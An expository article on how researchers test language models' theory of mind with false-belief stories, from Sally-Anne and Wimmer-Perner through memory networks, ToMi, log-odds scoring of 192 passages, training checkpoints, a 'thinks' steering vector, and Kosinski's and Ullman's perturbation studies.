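# How language models track the beliefs, opinions and mental states of characters

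## False-belief tests and how they reached language models

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, wants, knowledge and feelings to others and to use these to predict their behaviour. Psychologists have studied it in children since around 1980, mostly with very short stories in which one character ends up mistaken about something. In 2017 researchers began testing neural networks with written questions about similar stories, and they now test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in the same way. They want to find out whether a program distinguishes what happened in a story from what each character believes happened.

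In the best-known story, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. The test question is where Sally will look for her marble when she comes back.

Sally will look in the basket. To work this out, a reader has to keep track of where the marble is now (the box), where it was earlier (the basket), and where Sally thinks it is (the basket, since she left before Anne moved it). Sally's belief matches the marble's earlier location, which is a problem for testers because someone who only remembers that location will give the right answer without considering Sally at all.

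### Beliefs, knowledge and who has seen what

A belief is anything a person takes to be true, whether or not it is. A character's belief state is what that character takes to be true at a given point in a text. Knowledge differs from belief because a person can only know something that is true. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, illustrate the difference with two sentences. A speaker who says "Alex knows that Bo went to the store" also asserts that Bo went, while one who says "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" does not, and may be hinting that Alex is wrong. An opinion, such as a character's view that a marble is ugly, differs from both because no fact in the story could settle it.

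Beliefs depend on information access, meaning whether a character saw, heard or was told a given fact. Sally saw the marble go into the basket but did not see it come out, so she is mistaken about where it is. If she had never seen the marble, she would not know where it was, but she would not be mistaken about it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that preschoolers in North America and Europe understand that a person can lack knowledge before they understand that a person can believe something false.

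Beliefs can also be about other beliefs. "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" describes a first-order belief. "Anne thinks that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" describes a second-order belief, where the order is the depth of nesting.

Belief tracking means following what each character believes as events unfold, and keeping those beliefs separate from the facts. In fiction, Romeo drinks poison because he believes Juliet is dead, and a reader who registers only that she is alive can't make sense of what he does. Ordinary conversation also requires belief tracking. Suppose three colleagues agree to meet at two o'clock, one leaves the chat, and the other two move the meeting to four. To draft a message to the absent colleague, or predict when she will turn up, a model has to represent that she still expects to meet at two. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) point out in *Understanding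 Large Language Models* that people also fit their words to what they believe their listeners know. A model that loses track of who knows what will therefore misread many remarks that are clear to everyone in the room.

### Why psychologists chose false beliefs

In 1978 the primatologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. Several commentators, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, replied that correctly predicting another animal's behaviour would not settle the question. Bloom and German (2000) illustrate the argument in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*. Suppose A knows that some chocolate is in a basket, watches B search for food, and expects B to go to the basket. A may have attributed a belief to B, or may have relied only on where the chocolate actually is. These two methods give different predictions only when B's belief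 is false, so only then does A's prediction show which method A used.

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned this reasoning into an experiment, *Beliefs about beliefs* (1983). Children aged three to nine followed two sketches in which a character put an object in one place and someone moved it while the character was away. In the version that later researchers usually retell, a boy called Maxi has chocolate in a blue cupboard and his mother moves it to a green one. The children then had to show where the character would look. According to the abstract, reprinted in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry, none of the 3–4-year-olds pointed to the original place in both sketches, compared with 57% of the 4–6-year-olds and 86% of the 6–9-year-olds.

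Poor memory explains little of this. When 4–6-year-olds answered wrongly, they had forgotten the original place in only about 20% of cases. Wimmer and Perner also continued the sketches so that the character wanted either to inform a friend or to mislead a rival. A character with a false belief about the object's location would send the friend to the empty place and accidentally send the rival to the object. Children who had got the character's belief right predicted this 85% of the time, at every age. They could apply the false belief to a new situation, which is harder to explain as a lucky guess.

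Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified the procedure in 1985 so that they could use it with autistic children. They used dolls to act out the story of Sally, Anne and the marble. They asked each child where Sally would look, and also where the marble really was and where it had been at first, to check that the child had followed the events. On the question about Sally, 23 of 27 typically developing children answered correctly, as did 12 of 14 children with Down syndrome, but only 4 of 20 autistic children.

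A second kind of test, the unexpected-contents task, doesn't involve moving an object. The experimenter shows a child a familiar container, such as a crayon box, and opens it to reveal something else, such as birthday candles. The child then says what another person, who has not looked inside, will think is in the box. The mistaken belief comes from the label and from ordinary expectations about crayon boxes, so remembering where an object used to be doesn't help. The experimenter can also ask what the child thought was inside before the box was opened, and young children often get even that wrong. Sobel (2023), in *Growing out of your own mind*, pooled 91 papers and datasets on the task and found that three-year-olds did somewhat better on their own earlier belief than on another person's, while older children did better on the other person's.

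Perner, Susan Leekam and Wimmer used a Smarties tube to test false belief in the 1980s. In *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief* (1987), they considered whether children failed because they forgot essential facts, did not know what people normally expect, or misunderstood the question. The younger three-year-olds still failed when they remembered the facts and the experimenters had taken steps against the other two problems. Such children are not guessing either. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, children around the world go from consistently giving the object's real location, which is the wrong answer, to consistently answering correctly, typically in the preschool years.

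Researchers still disagree about what it means when a child fails the test. Bloom and German object that passing takes a good deal besides theory of mind. The child must follow two characters, remember two locations, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she *should*. Three-year-olds also fail a task that replaces the false belief with a photograph. Someone photographs a scene, then changes the scene, and the child has to say what the photograph shows. And much younger children show some grasp of other minds. Two-year-olds who wanted a toy from a high shelf named it and pointed to it more often if their parent had not seen it put there. Bloom and German conclude that we can learn a lot about a child's understanding from a pass but little from a failure.

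### The first neural networks

Computer models of the false-belief task existed well before 2017, but their input was not ordinary sentences. Grant, Nematzadeh and Griffiths (2017), in *How Can Memory-Augmented Neural Networks Pass a False-Belief Task?*, rewrote the task as a few lines of plain English followed by a question, in the style of bAbi, a set of toy reading exercises from Facebook. They gave it to a memory network, a type of neural network that could already do most of those exercises. Such a network converts every sentence $i$ of the story into a list of numbers $m_i$ and the question into another list $u$, and then computes a weight for each sentence:

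$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u \cdot m_i)}{\sum_j \exp(u \cdot m_j)}$$

The weights add up to one, and the sentences that best match the question contribute most to the answer.

Grant and colleagues trained the network on fifteen mixtures of stories. Some stories stated beliefs outright ("Sally believes the milk is in the pantry") and others described only actions, as the test stories did. In one of the failures, the network trained on stories in which stated beliefs lead to a search, then passed the false-belief test but failed the true-belief control, a matching story in which Sally sees the move and so has a true belief. It had apparently learned to find the sentence containing both "Sally" and a container and return that container. This rule gives the right answer in the false-belief story, where the sentence is "Sally placed the milk in the pantry". Only the control exposed the failure, because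 there Sally sees Anne move the milk to the fridge and the rule still gives "pantry".

Even when the training set contained equal numbers of both kinds of test story, median accuracy was only about 55%. Grant and colleagues then gave the network a separate memory for each character, holding only the sentences that the character had witnessed. Accuracy rose under every training condition and was close to perfect after the most varied one. However, this improvement relied on the researchers supplying the record of who had witnessed which sentence, and working that out from the text is a large part of what a human reader does.

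*Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018) added questions about second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what someone else believes. The idea came from a 1985 experiment by Perner and Wimmer, in which an ice-cream man tells John that he is moving his van from the park to the church, and then tells Mary too. John thinks Mary will go to the park for ice cream, because he doesn't know she has been told about the move. Children generally manage such questions about two years after they pass the first-order ones.

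In the network version Anne moves milk from the fridge to the pantry. Sally may stay and watch, or leave before the move, or leave and then come back once Anne has gone and see the milk in its new place. Each story comes with four questions, and the correct answers are these:

| Question | Sally stays | Sally leaves | Sally leaves, then returns unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was the milk at the beginning? | fridge | fridge | fridge |
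| Where is the milk really? | pantry | pantry | pantry |
| Where will Sally look for the milk? | pantry | fridge | pantry |
| Where does Anne think that Sally searches for the milk? | pantry | fridge | fridge |

No single rule, such as always answering with the first place or the last place, gives the right answer to every question in the table. Nematzadeh and colleagues counted a network as successful only if its accuracy exceeded 95%. They tested four networks, and the best version of each scored 100% on stories with one episode. Scores fell to between 82% and 94% when stories contained several episodes, and to between 77% and 89% when a few irrelevant sentences were added. Accuracy on some questions was much lower than these averages. The plain memory network correctly predicted where a mistaken Sally would look 17.3% of the time.

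All four networks also fell short when asked where the milk was at the beginning, a question that doesn't depend on what anyone believes. One of them, the Relation Network, got only 34.9% on one type of story. At least some of the difficulty, then, was in keeping track of two incompatible versions of the world at once. In a follow-up, *Exploiting Attention to Reveal Shortcomings in Memory Models*, Burns, Nematzadeh and colleagues examined which sentences a memory network weighted and concluded that its successes came from recognising the type of story.

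### Language models and how they give an answer

Those networks learned from thousands of near-identical toy stories. Developers train a large language model to predict what comes next in enormous quantities of text, most of it from the internet, and they don't have to train it on false-belief stories in particular. As Keller and Eisenmann explain, the model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words ("unhappiness" might become "un", "h" and "appiness"), and represents each token as a list of numbers. Successive layers adjust each list according to the surrounding text, so that "bat" loses its animal features if "baseball" came earlier. The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

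A language model may well have seen false-belief tests in its training data. Psychologists have published the Sally-Anne story many times, and Keller and Eisenmann note that the training data of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, probably included the older test items. This is a problem for Bloom and German's rule that success is the informative result. The rule is reasonable for three-year-olds, who have not read the published tests. Researchers dispute whether language models really pass, and much of the evidence comes from changing small details of the stories.

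A tester can get an answer out of a model in two ways. One is to compare probabilities. The tester supplies the story and an unfinished sentence such as "Sally thinks the marble is in the", and checks whether "basket" or "box" is the likelier continuation. If a word $w$ consists of several tokens $t_1, \dots, t_k$, its probability after the context $c$ is, to a first approximation, the product

$$P(w \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(t_i \mid c, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

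Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to possible answers, with a correction to make sure that "box" counted as a whole word and not as the start of a longer one. Another method is to ask the question and let the model write a reply. The model picks a token, adds it to the text, computes new probabilities and continues until the reply is complete. A person or another program then has to judge the reply. Free text is closer to how people use these systems. Comparing probabilities avoids disagreement over what a reply meant, but it requires access to the probabilities, which companies do not always release.

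Models also differ in the training they receive after this first stage. A base model has had only next-token training and continues whatever text it gets, so it may follow a question with another question. Developers make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further on examples of instructions and suitable responses, and often on human ratings of its output. A reasoning model has had more training to work through a problem at length in writing before it answers.

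Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models among 17 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They used 192 variants of twelve false-belief stories and confirmed that the stories were absent from the training data of two model families, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. Instruction-tuned and reasoning models both answered more accurately than base models. Because the method measures the model's probabilities immediately after the unfinished sentence, a reasoning model can't write out its working first. The comparison therefore measures how the additional training affected the model's immediate answer, but not any effect of the working.

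## How a false-belief item is built and scored

A false-belief item is a false-belief story and its question. Most writers use the same rule to decide what a character believes at each point in the story. The character's belief about where an object is changes only when the character sees the object somewhere new or hears that it has moved.

### The update rule

Let $x_t$ be the object's real location after event $t$, and let $b_c(t)$ be the place where character $c$ believes the object to be at that point. Then

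$$b_c(t) = \begin{cases} x_t & \text{if } c \text{ sees or hears at event } t \text{ where the object is} \\ b_c(t-1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose Omar and Lena are in a kitchen with a drawer, a tin and a cupboard, all of which stay shut when nobody is using them. The rule gives these values after each of five events:

| Event | Real location | Lena's belief | Omar's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
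| 1. Omar puts the keys in the drawer while Lena watches. | drawer | drawer | drawer |
| 2. Omar moves the keys to the tin while Lena watches. | tin | tin | tin |
| 3. Lena leaves the kitchen. | tin | tin | tin |
| 4. Omar moves the keys to the cupboard. | cupboard | tin | cupboard |
| 5. Lena comes back. | cupboard | tin | cupboard |

A tester can now ask a reality question (where are the keys?), answered by the cupboard, a memory question (where were the keys at the beginning?), answered by the drawer, and a belief question (where will Lena look for the keys?), answered by the tin. Event 2 makes the memory and belief answers differ, so remembering where the keys started is not enough to answer the belief question.

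Event 5 depends on a convention that stories rarely state. Lena learns nothing when she comes back because the cupboard is shut. Nematzadeh and colleagues instead treated every container in their stories as transparent, so a character who enters a room sees where the object is, and Lena would look in the cupboard. They wanted to avoid sentences such as "Sally looks inside the pantry", because a network could learn to give a fixed answer whenever one appeared. The rule also assumes that people tell the truth. If Omar told Lena on her return that the keys were in the drawer, she would believe they were there and not at $x_5$.

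Braüner (2013), in *Hybrid-Logical Reasoning in False-Belief Tasks*, turned the same reasoning into a formal proof. Write $p_t$ for "$p$ is true at time $t$", and put $S$, $B$ or $D$ in front of it for "the person sees", "believes" or "deduces" that it is. The proof uses three principles:

$$S\,p_t \Rightarrow B\,p_t \qquad\quad D\,p_t \Rightarrow B\,p_t \qquad\quad \text{if } t<u \text{ and } B\,p_t, \text{ then } D\,p_u \text{ unless } B(\text{not } p_u)$$

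People believe what they see and what they deduce. By the last formula, someone who believed something at time $t$ deduces that it still holds at a later time $u$, unless they have come to believe the opposite. Lena saw the keys in the tin at event 2. At event 5 she has no belief that the keys have left it, so she deduces that they are still there. Braüner points out that the object's actual position plays no part in the proof, so a reader has to set aside the latest information about where the object is to answer the belief question.

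The same rule applies to things other than minds. A photograph of the open tin taken at event 2 would still show the keys there after Omar moved them. A correct answer alone therefore doesn't show that a model uses a mechanism specific to beliefs. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found that models rely partly on a general mechanism for detecting when a representation no longer matches the current state of the world.

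### Generated stories and ToMi

A program that applies the update rule can write thousands of stories and label them with the right answers, but it can also leave patterns in them. Nematzadeh and colleagues generated each type of story from its own template. In their printed examples, the true-belief story has four sentences, the false-belief story has five, and the story with a mistaken belief about a belief has seven. A network could therefore identify the type by counting sentences, or by checking whether anyone "exited" and "entered" again. Once it has identified the type, it only has to learn, for each question, whether the answer is the object's first or second location.

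*Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* (Le, Boureau and Nickel, 2019) introduced a new set of stories, ToMi, to remove such regularities. The ToMi generator puts two characters in a room with an object in a container and randomly picks which character will move the object.

In the shortest stories, two more events follow, in an order the generator picks at random. One character (Anne) moves the object, and the other (Sally) leaves the room. If Anne moves the object first, Sally sees the move and her belief is true, but if Sally leaves first, her belief is false. Both stories contain exactly the same sentences, so a network can't tell them apart by counting sentences or looking for the word "exits" and has to use the order of events.

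Longer stories contain a move and two changes of room, again in random order. Sally may leave and then return to the same room or enter a different one, and she can see the object again only if she returns to the same room. Whether Anne has left by then determines what she believes about Sally's belief. The generator also inserts distractions at random points: a third character who comes and goes, and up to two remarks that someone likes or hates an object or container. As it writes, the generator records what every character believes, much as the table above does for Omar and Lena. It uses that record to classify each finished story, then discards surplus stories until the three types are equally common.

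According to *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (2023), ToMi's stories left it unclear where some containers were. People filled the gap with common sense, so their answers changed with the noun in the story and sometimes disagreed with ToMi's label. Some questions about nested beliefs also had the wrong label. The paper corrected those labels and added sentences stating where each container was. Researchers still use ToMi, which now has 5,994 questions according to *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025).

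### The 192 passages

Large language models don't need thousands of practice stories, so a tester can write a few test stories by hand and control them closely. For *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote twelve new scenarios that could not have appeared in the training data of GPT-3, the OpenAI model they were testing.

In one scenario, Sean puts his book in a box and takes a sweater out of a basket. Anna then moves the book from the box to the basket. Sean either watches her move it and then leaves to get something to eat, or leaves first and misses the move. He comes back wanting to read, and the passage stops just before the word for where he expects the book to be. The box is the start location and the basket is the end location. The sweater has no role in the plot, but including it lets the passage mention the box and the basket twice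 each.

Four features of each scenario vary independently:

| Feature | One setting | The other setting |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge state | Sean misses the move (false belief) | Sean watches the move (true belief) |
| Verb cue | "Sean thinks the book is in the…" | "Sean goes to get the book from the…" |
| Location mentioned first | start | end |
| Location mentioned last | start | end |

That makes $2^4 = 16$ versions of each scenario and $12 \times 16 = 192$ passages. Small rewordings change the order of mention. For example, Anna can move the book "from the box to the basket" or "to the basket from the box".

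With this balance, crude rules score exactly 50%. A model that always names the start location gets every false-belief passage right and every true-belief passage wrong, and one that always names the book's real location does the reverse. Naming whichever place is mentioned first, or last, is correct for half of each group. The design doesn't exclude every shortcut, because each passage has to convey whether Sean saw the move, and a model could rely on a word such as "watches" without tracking anything else.

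### Scoring by log-odds

The score for a passage is the log-odds, the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the two locations as the next word:

$$L = \log p(\text{start}) - \log p(\text{end})$$

Suppose a model gives "box" a probability of 0.30 and "basket" 0.10. Then $L = \ln(0.30/0.10) = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$. The positive score means the model favours the start location, which is correct if Sean missed the move and wrong if he watched it. Probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01 would give the same score because the score depends only on their ratio.

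Researchers calculate two measures from these scores. Accuracy is the share of passages in which $L$ has the right sign. Sensitivity to knowledge state is whether $L$ is reliably higher when the character missed the move than when the character saw it. A model can be sensitive and still give wrong answers. If $L$ is 2.0 when Sean was away and 0.5 when he watched, $L$ changes in the right direction, but the model favours "box" both times and so gets the passage in which he watched wrong.

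The 2022 GPT-3 model text-davinci-002 was sensitive to what the character knew and reached 74.5% accuracy. When it could generate any next word, rather than being restricted to the two locations, its accuracy was 73.4%. The smallest GPT-3 models did no better than chance.

Trott, Jones and colleagues also gave the passages to 1,156 people online, one passage each. They asked each person where the object was at the start and at the end of the story, and 513 got at least one of these checks wrong. Without those people, human accuracy was 82.7%. When the researchers kept them and dropped only answers that named neither location, it was 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's 74.5%. GPT-3's score covers all the passages, including the 14% on which it failed at least one check. There is a good case for the exclusions, because three quarters of the wrong check answers named neither location and probably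 came from people who weren't paying attention. But they limit the 82.7% figure to attentive readers who had followed the story.

The researchers wanted to know how much of the human ability a learner could pick up from language alone. They predicted people's answers from GPT-3's probabilities, then added information about whether Sean saw the move. This improved the prediction considerably, so people were using what Sean saw in a way that GPT-3's probabilities did not reflect.

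### Results from 41 open models

A result from one model is weak evidence about language models in general, and OpenAI has since withdrawn text-davinci-002. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, repeated the test on 41 open-weight models from five families: Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5. For each one, they fitted a statistical model of the log-odds and checked whether leaving out knowledge state made the fit significantly worse. After correction for the number of tests, 14 of the 41 language models were sensitive to knowledge state, all in the right direction.

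The 41 models averaged 56.4% accuracy, not far above chance. The best were versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, which scored 74.5%, the same as GPT-3 and below the 82.7% for people. None of the models accounted for the effect of knowledge state on human answers.

Model size was the only property that clearly predicted accuracy. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. After controlling for size, neither the amount of training text nor instruction tuning had a significant effect. The trend is loose, since the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 did better than the 32-billion-parameter version. It also gives little reason to expect size alone to close the gap with people. Trott, Taylor and colleagues separately ran seven larger models, most with 70 billion parameters or more. All seven were sensitive to knowledge state, but the best, Llama 3 70B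 Instruct, scored 73.4%.

These figures come mostly from small models and exclude closed commercial systems, which the researchers thought might do better. The scoring is also based only on the next word of an unfinished sentence, which is an unusual way to use an instruction-tuned model. When the researchers gave the passages to 21 instruction-tuned models as questions, in the format of their training, average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, and the best models didn't improve. So the format explains little of the shortfall, though the models still couldn't write out any working before answering.

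### True-belief errors and the word "thinks"

A single accuracy figure combines scores on false-belief and true-belief passages, which can move in opposite directions. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found this when they gave their 17 models the same 192 passages. Larger models did better overall because they improved on the false-belief passages. They did worse on the true-belief passages, where the character saw everything and the answer is where the object is. Adults also find the true-belief passages slightly harder, but the difference is much smaller. Young children find the false-belief passages harder.

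Much of this comes from the verb in the last sentence. The table gives accuracy for the four sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model only learns to predict text:

| Parameters | False belief, "goes to get" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 29% | 77% | 75% |
| 7 billion | 4% | 56% | 100% | 69% |
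| 13 billion | 54% | 94% | 90% | 19% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 98% | 75% | 35% |

After "goes to get", the 7-billion-parameter model nearly always names the place where the object really is. After "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model names the object's old location in 94% of false-belief passages, but it also does so in 81% of true-belief passages, where the character watched the object move. What the character saw therefore changes the rate of that answer by only 13 percentage points. After "goes to get", the difference is 44 points, so the model makes more use of what the character saw with that wording, even though its false-belief score is lower.

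A tester who used only false-belief passages ending in "thinks" would miss this altogether and see accuracy climb steadily with size.

Trott, Jones and colleagues noticed that the word "thinks" shifted GPT-3's answers towards the start location. Trott, Taylor and colleagues later found the same effect in people, and its size was almost exactly in the middle of the range for the 41 models. But knowledge state affected people's answers much more than any model's.

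Linguists explain why "thinks" hints at a mistake by comparing it with "knows", a factive verb, which implies that its content is true. A speaker who is sure that someone has a fact right would normally use "knows", so choosing the weaker "thinks" suggests that the speaker had a reason not to, perhaps that the belief is false. The philosopher and linguist Emmanuel Chemla has analysed this kind of hint, called an anti-presupposition. If writers tend to use "thinks" where belief and fact differ, a model that learns to predict text can learn the association.

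On this account, the true-belief passages with "thinks" are slightly odd English. Sean has just watched Anna put the book in the basket, so a narrator would be unlikely to write that he *thinks* it is there. The verb may make a reader suspect that something has gone wrong. That can excuse some wrong answers, but it can't justify naming the box in 81% of cases when the passage states that the character watched the move. Kouwenhoven and colleagues hold that the verb interferes with whatever reasoning the models do about belief, but that its influence doesn't show that they do none.

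Post-training changes the pattern without removing it. Instruction tuning improved accuracy on false-belief passages ending in "goes to get", where models had done worst. Training for reasoning lowered accuracy on those passages again, and on true-belief passages too, so the reasoning models' higher average came from false-belief passages with "thinks".

To test whether the verb really drives the answers, Kouwenhoven and colleagues intervened inside the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters. They ran it on pairs of passages that were the same except for the ending, "thinks" or "goes to get", and recorded the list of numbers by which the model represents the last token at a given layer. The difference between the two lists gave them a "think" vector $v$. They then ran the model on other passages and changed its internal state $h$ at that layer:

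$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

They added the vector with $\lambda = 1$ and subtracted it with $\lambda = -1$. They always built the vector from eleven of the twelve scenarios and tested it on the remaining one, so it could not contain details of the test story.

The intervention worked best in layers 10 to 12. Adding the vector to "goes to get" passages raised false-belief accuracy and lowered true-belief accuracy, as if the passages had contained "thinks" instead. Subtracting it lowered false-belief accuracy and raised true-belief accuracy, both in these passages and in those that did contain "thinks". Contrary to this pattern, adding the vector to false-belief passages that already contained "thinks" made the answers worse, perhaps because accuracy there was already near its maximum and the addition only disrupted the model.

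This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the internal state and the answers changed with it. It is less certain that the vector represents the meaning of "think", because the two endings also differ in other wording, such as "in the" and "from the", and the vector contains all of those differences. The study used only these two verb cues, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues recommend repeating it with verbs such as "believe" and "assume".

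### When the ability appears in training

OLMo 2 and Pythia have public checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved at intervals during training. Researchers can run the 192 passages on each copy to see when in training accuracy rises.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared results on the false-belief passages with results on BLiMP, a test of whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 passed 80% on BLiMP within its first 25 billion tokens of training text, but it needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on the false-belief test. Its false-belief accuracy kept fluctuating, while its BLiMP score held steady.

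Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, compared OLMo 2 with Pythia to separate the effects of size and training. The largest Pythia model they tested has 12 billion parameters, close to OLMo 2's 13 billion, but it was trained on about 299 billion tokens, compared with 5 trillion for OLMo 2. Every Pythia model stayed at chance, and the smallest OLMo 2 model, with 1 billion parameters, did too, despite training on 4 trillion tokens. Only the two larger OLMo 2 models improved, and they did so towards the end of pre-training. A model apparently needs both size and a lot of text. Children need far less language. Trott, Jones and colleagues cite estimates that a child has heard between 30 and 110 million words by the age of ten.

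The "thinks" effect also appeared late in the pre-training of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Near the end, the model's accuracy on true-belief passages with "thinks" suddenly fell below chance. At about the same time, its accuracy on false-belief passages with "goes to get" improved. In both cases the model was naming the old location more often, so the improvement isn't clear evidence that it understood belief better.

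Rivière and colleagues then tested whether the model had learned the facts of a story before it learned to answer questions about belief. In one passage, David stores wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge. The researchers asked where the wine was at the start, where it was at the end, who put it in the garage, and who moved it to the fridge. The 13-billion-parameter model learned to give both locations and name the person who moved the object before it learned to answer the belief questions, and its answers were more accurate. One would expect this order if belief tracking builds on a record of events.

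But the model could not reliably say who had put the object in its first location, and tended to name the character who moved it later. It also made mistakes about that second character's beliefs. Marta moved the wine herself, so she knows where it is, yet the model favoured the garage, the wine's earlier location, when completing "Marta thinks the wine is in the". It leaned further towards the garage when David had missed the move, as though his mistaken belief had carried over to her. The model still confused who had put the object in each place after the researchers reworded the questions to be almost identical, so the original phrasing was probably not the cause.

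## What small changes to the story do to the answers

Replacing "goes to get" with "thinks" does not change the facts of a story. Researchers have also changed the facts, for instance by making a container transparent so that the character can see what is in it and is no longer mistaken. This kind of edit is a perturbation, a small change that alters the right answer or removes a familiar cue. Much of the work on perturbations responds to an early 2023 claim that language models had acquired theory of mind without anyone intending it.

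### Kosinski's forty tasks

Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave 40 false-belief stories to successive OpenAI models. The first version of GPT-3, from 2020, solved about 40% of them, and a version from January 2022 solved 70%. The newest, davinci-003 (a GPT-3.5 model), solved 90%. Kosinski proposed that because people write a great deal about characters who believe different things, tracking beliefs would help a program learn to predict their writing, and the program might learn to do so as a by-product.

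After reviewers found confounds in the stories, Kosinski rewrote them and added controls. The much stricter version in the journal PNAS, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), divides its tasks equally between unexpected contents and an object that someone moves. In one unexpected-contents task, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before, and she reads the label without looking inside. The model then completes two sentences in separate runs. In one, Sam opens the bag and can see that it is full of ___ (correctly, "popcorn"). In the other, she phones a friend to say that she has found a bag full of ___ (correctly, "chocolate").

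Each false-belief story has three true-belief controls. In the bag story's controls, Sam looks inside before she reads the label, the label correctly says "popcorn", or a cousin phones to tell her what is in the bag and she believes him. When the story is about a moved object, the character watches the move, hears about it, or the other person puts the object back. All four stories also have a reversed version, which in the bag story swaps popcorn and chocolate. Each task therefore has eight stories and 16 unfinished sentences, for a total of 640 sentences across all tasks. A model solves a task only if it completes all 16 sentences correctly.

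This is a severe rule. If a model completes each sentence correctly with probability $q$, and its errors are independent of one another, the share of tasks it solves is

$$P(\text{task solved}) = q^{16}$$

A model that is right 98% of the time would solve about 72% of the tasks, and one that is right 90% of the time would solve 19%.

Under the new design, davinci-003 fell from 90% to 20%. Rewriting the stories lowered its score by 30 points and adding the controls lowered it by another 40, so many of its early successes came from answers that it also gave when the character was not mistaken. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75%, solving 90% of the unexpected-contents tasks and 60% of those with a moved object. Kosinski compares the 75% with the average for six-year-olds in a pooled analysis of 178 studies, but the comparison is loose because studies of children seldom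 apply so strict a rule. Going by the formula, the gap between the two models' scores under the new design could come from a difference of about eight points on each sentence.

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave the same tests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 70B and about 50 people per test. Each model took each test in 15 separate sessions during 2023. On false-belief stories, all three models and nearly all the people scored at or near the maximum. Scores were about the same on new stories with the same logic but different details, where only five of 51 people made a mistake. The stories may still be harder for people, who, as Strachan and colleagues point out, have to set aside what they themselves know about the object's location. A program with no viewpoint of its own may not need to do this.

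### Ullman's changes, one at a time

The psychologist Tomer Ullman replied to the first preprint in the month it appeared, with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He took two of the stories that GPT-3.5 had passed and edited each in four ways. One was the story about the bag of popcorn. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves the cat to a box while John is away. The percentages are the probabilities that GPT-3.5 gave to its preferred word when completing a sentence about what the character believes or thinks.

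| Change to the story | What the character should believe | GPT-3.5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn, since Sam can see it | Chocolate (95%) |
| Sam cannot read | Nothing definite, since the label is useless to her | Chocolate (98%) |
| A friend has told Sam to ignore the label, and she believes the friend | Popcorn | Chocolate (97%) |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | Chocolate (87%) |
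| Both of the cat's containers are transparent | The new container, since John can see the cat on his return | The old container (94%) |
| The cat sits *on* the basket and then *on* the box | On the box, for the same reason | On the basket (97%) |
| Mark phones to say he is going to move the cat, and John believes him | The box | The basket (97%) |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | The box | The basket (99%) |

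Most of these follow directly from the update rule. The unreadable label is different because Sam has not seen the popcorn and can't read the label, so she doesn't know what is in the bag. "Chocolate" and "popcorn" are both wrong, and a test that compares only those two words cannot credit the right answer. Ullman asks only that the model not favour "chocolate".

GPT-3.5's answers could also change for reasons unrelated to the story. When the text about the transparent bag ended with Sam being delighted and loving to eat something, the model gave "popcorn" a probability of 58% and "chocolate" 36%. Ullman had first reported the opposite result, and later found that an accidental double space in the prompt had made "chocolate" the more likely word. This supports the criticism that the model was fragile, and is also a reason not to draw strong conclusions from any single item.

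Some of the edited stories contain conflicting cues. Ullman kept the sentence saying that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, even in the version where Mark has phoned him about the cat. The order of events also matters. In Ullman's trusted-friend story, the friend speaks before Sam reads the label, but in Kosinski's control, the cousin phones afterwards. A model that relies on the latest information would fail Ullman's story and pass Kosinski's. Ullman noticed that a label read at the end of the story strongly influenced GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 may show a slight version of the same effect. In Kosinski's worked example, GPT-4 answered "popcorn" 99.6% of the time when the cousin's call came last, but 88.5% when Sam looked in the bag and then read the label.

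In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) altered the transparent-container story in small increments, each testing one explanation of why models fail on it. Their results suggest that models often fail to infer that a person who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. Such a model may handle beliefs well enough when it is clear what the character has seen.

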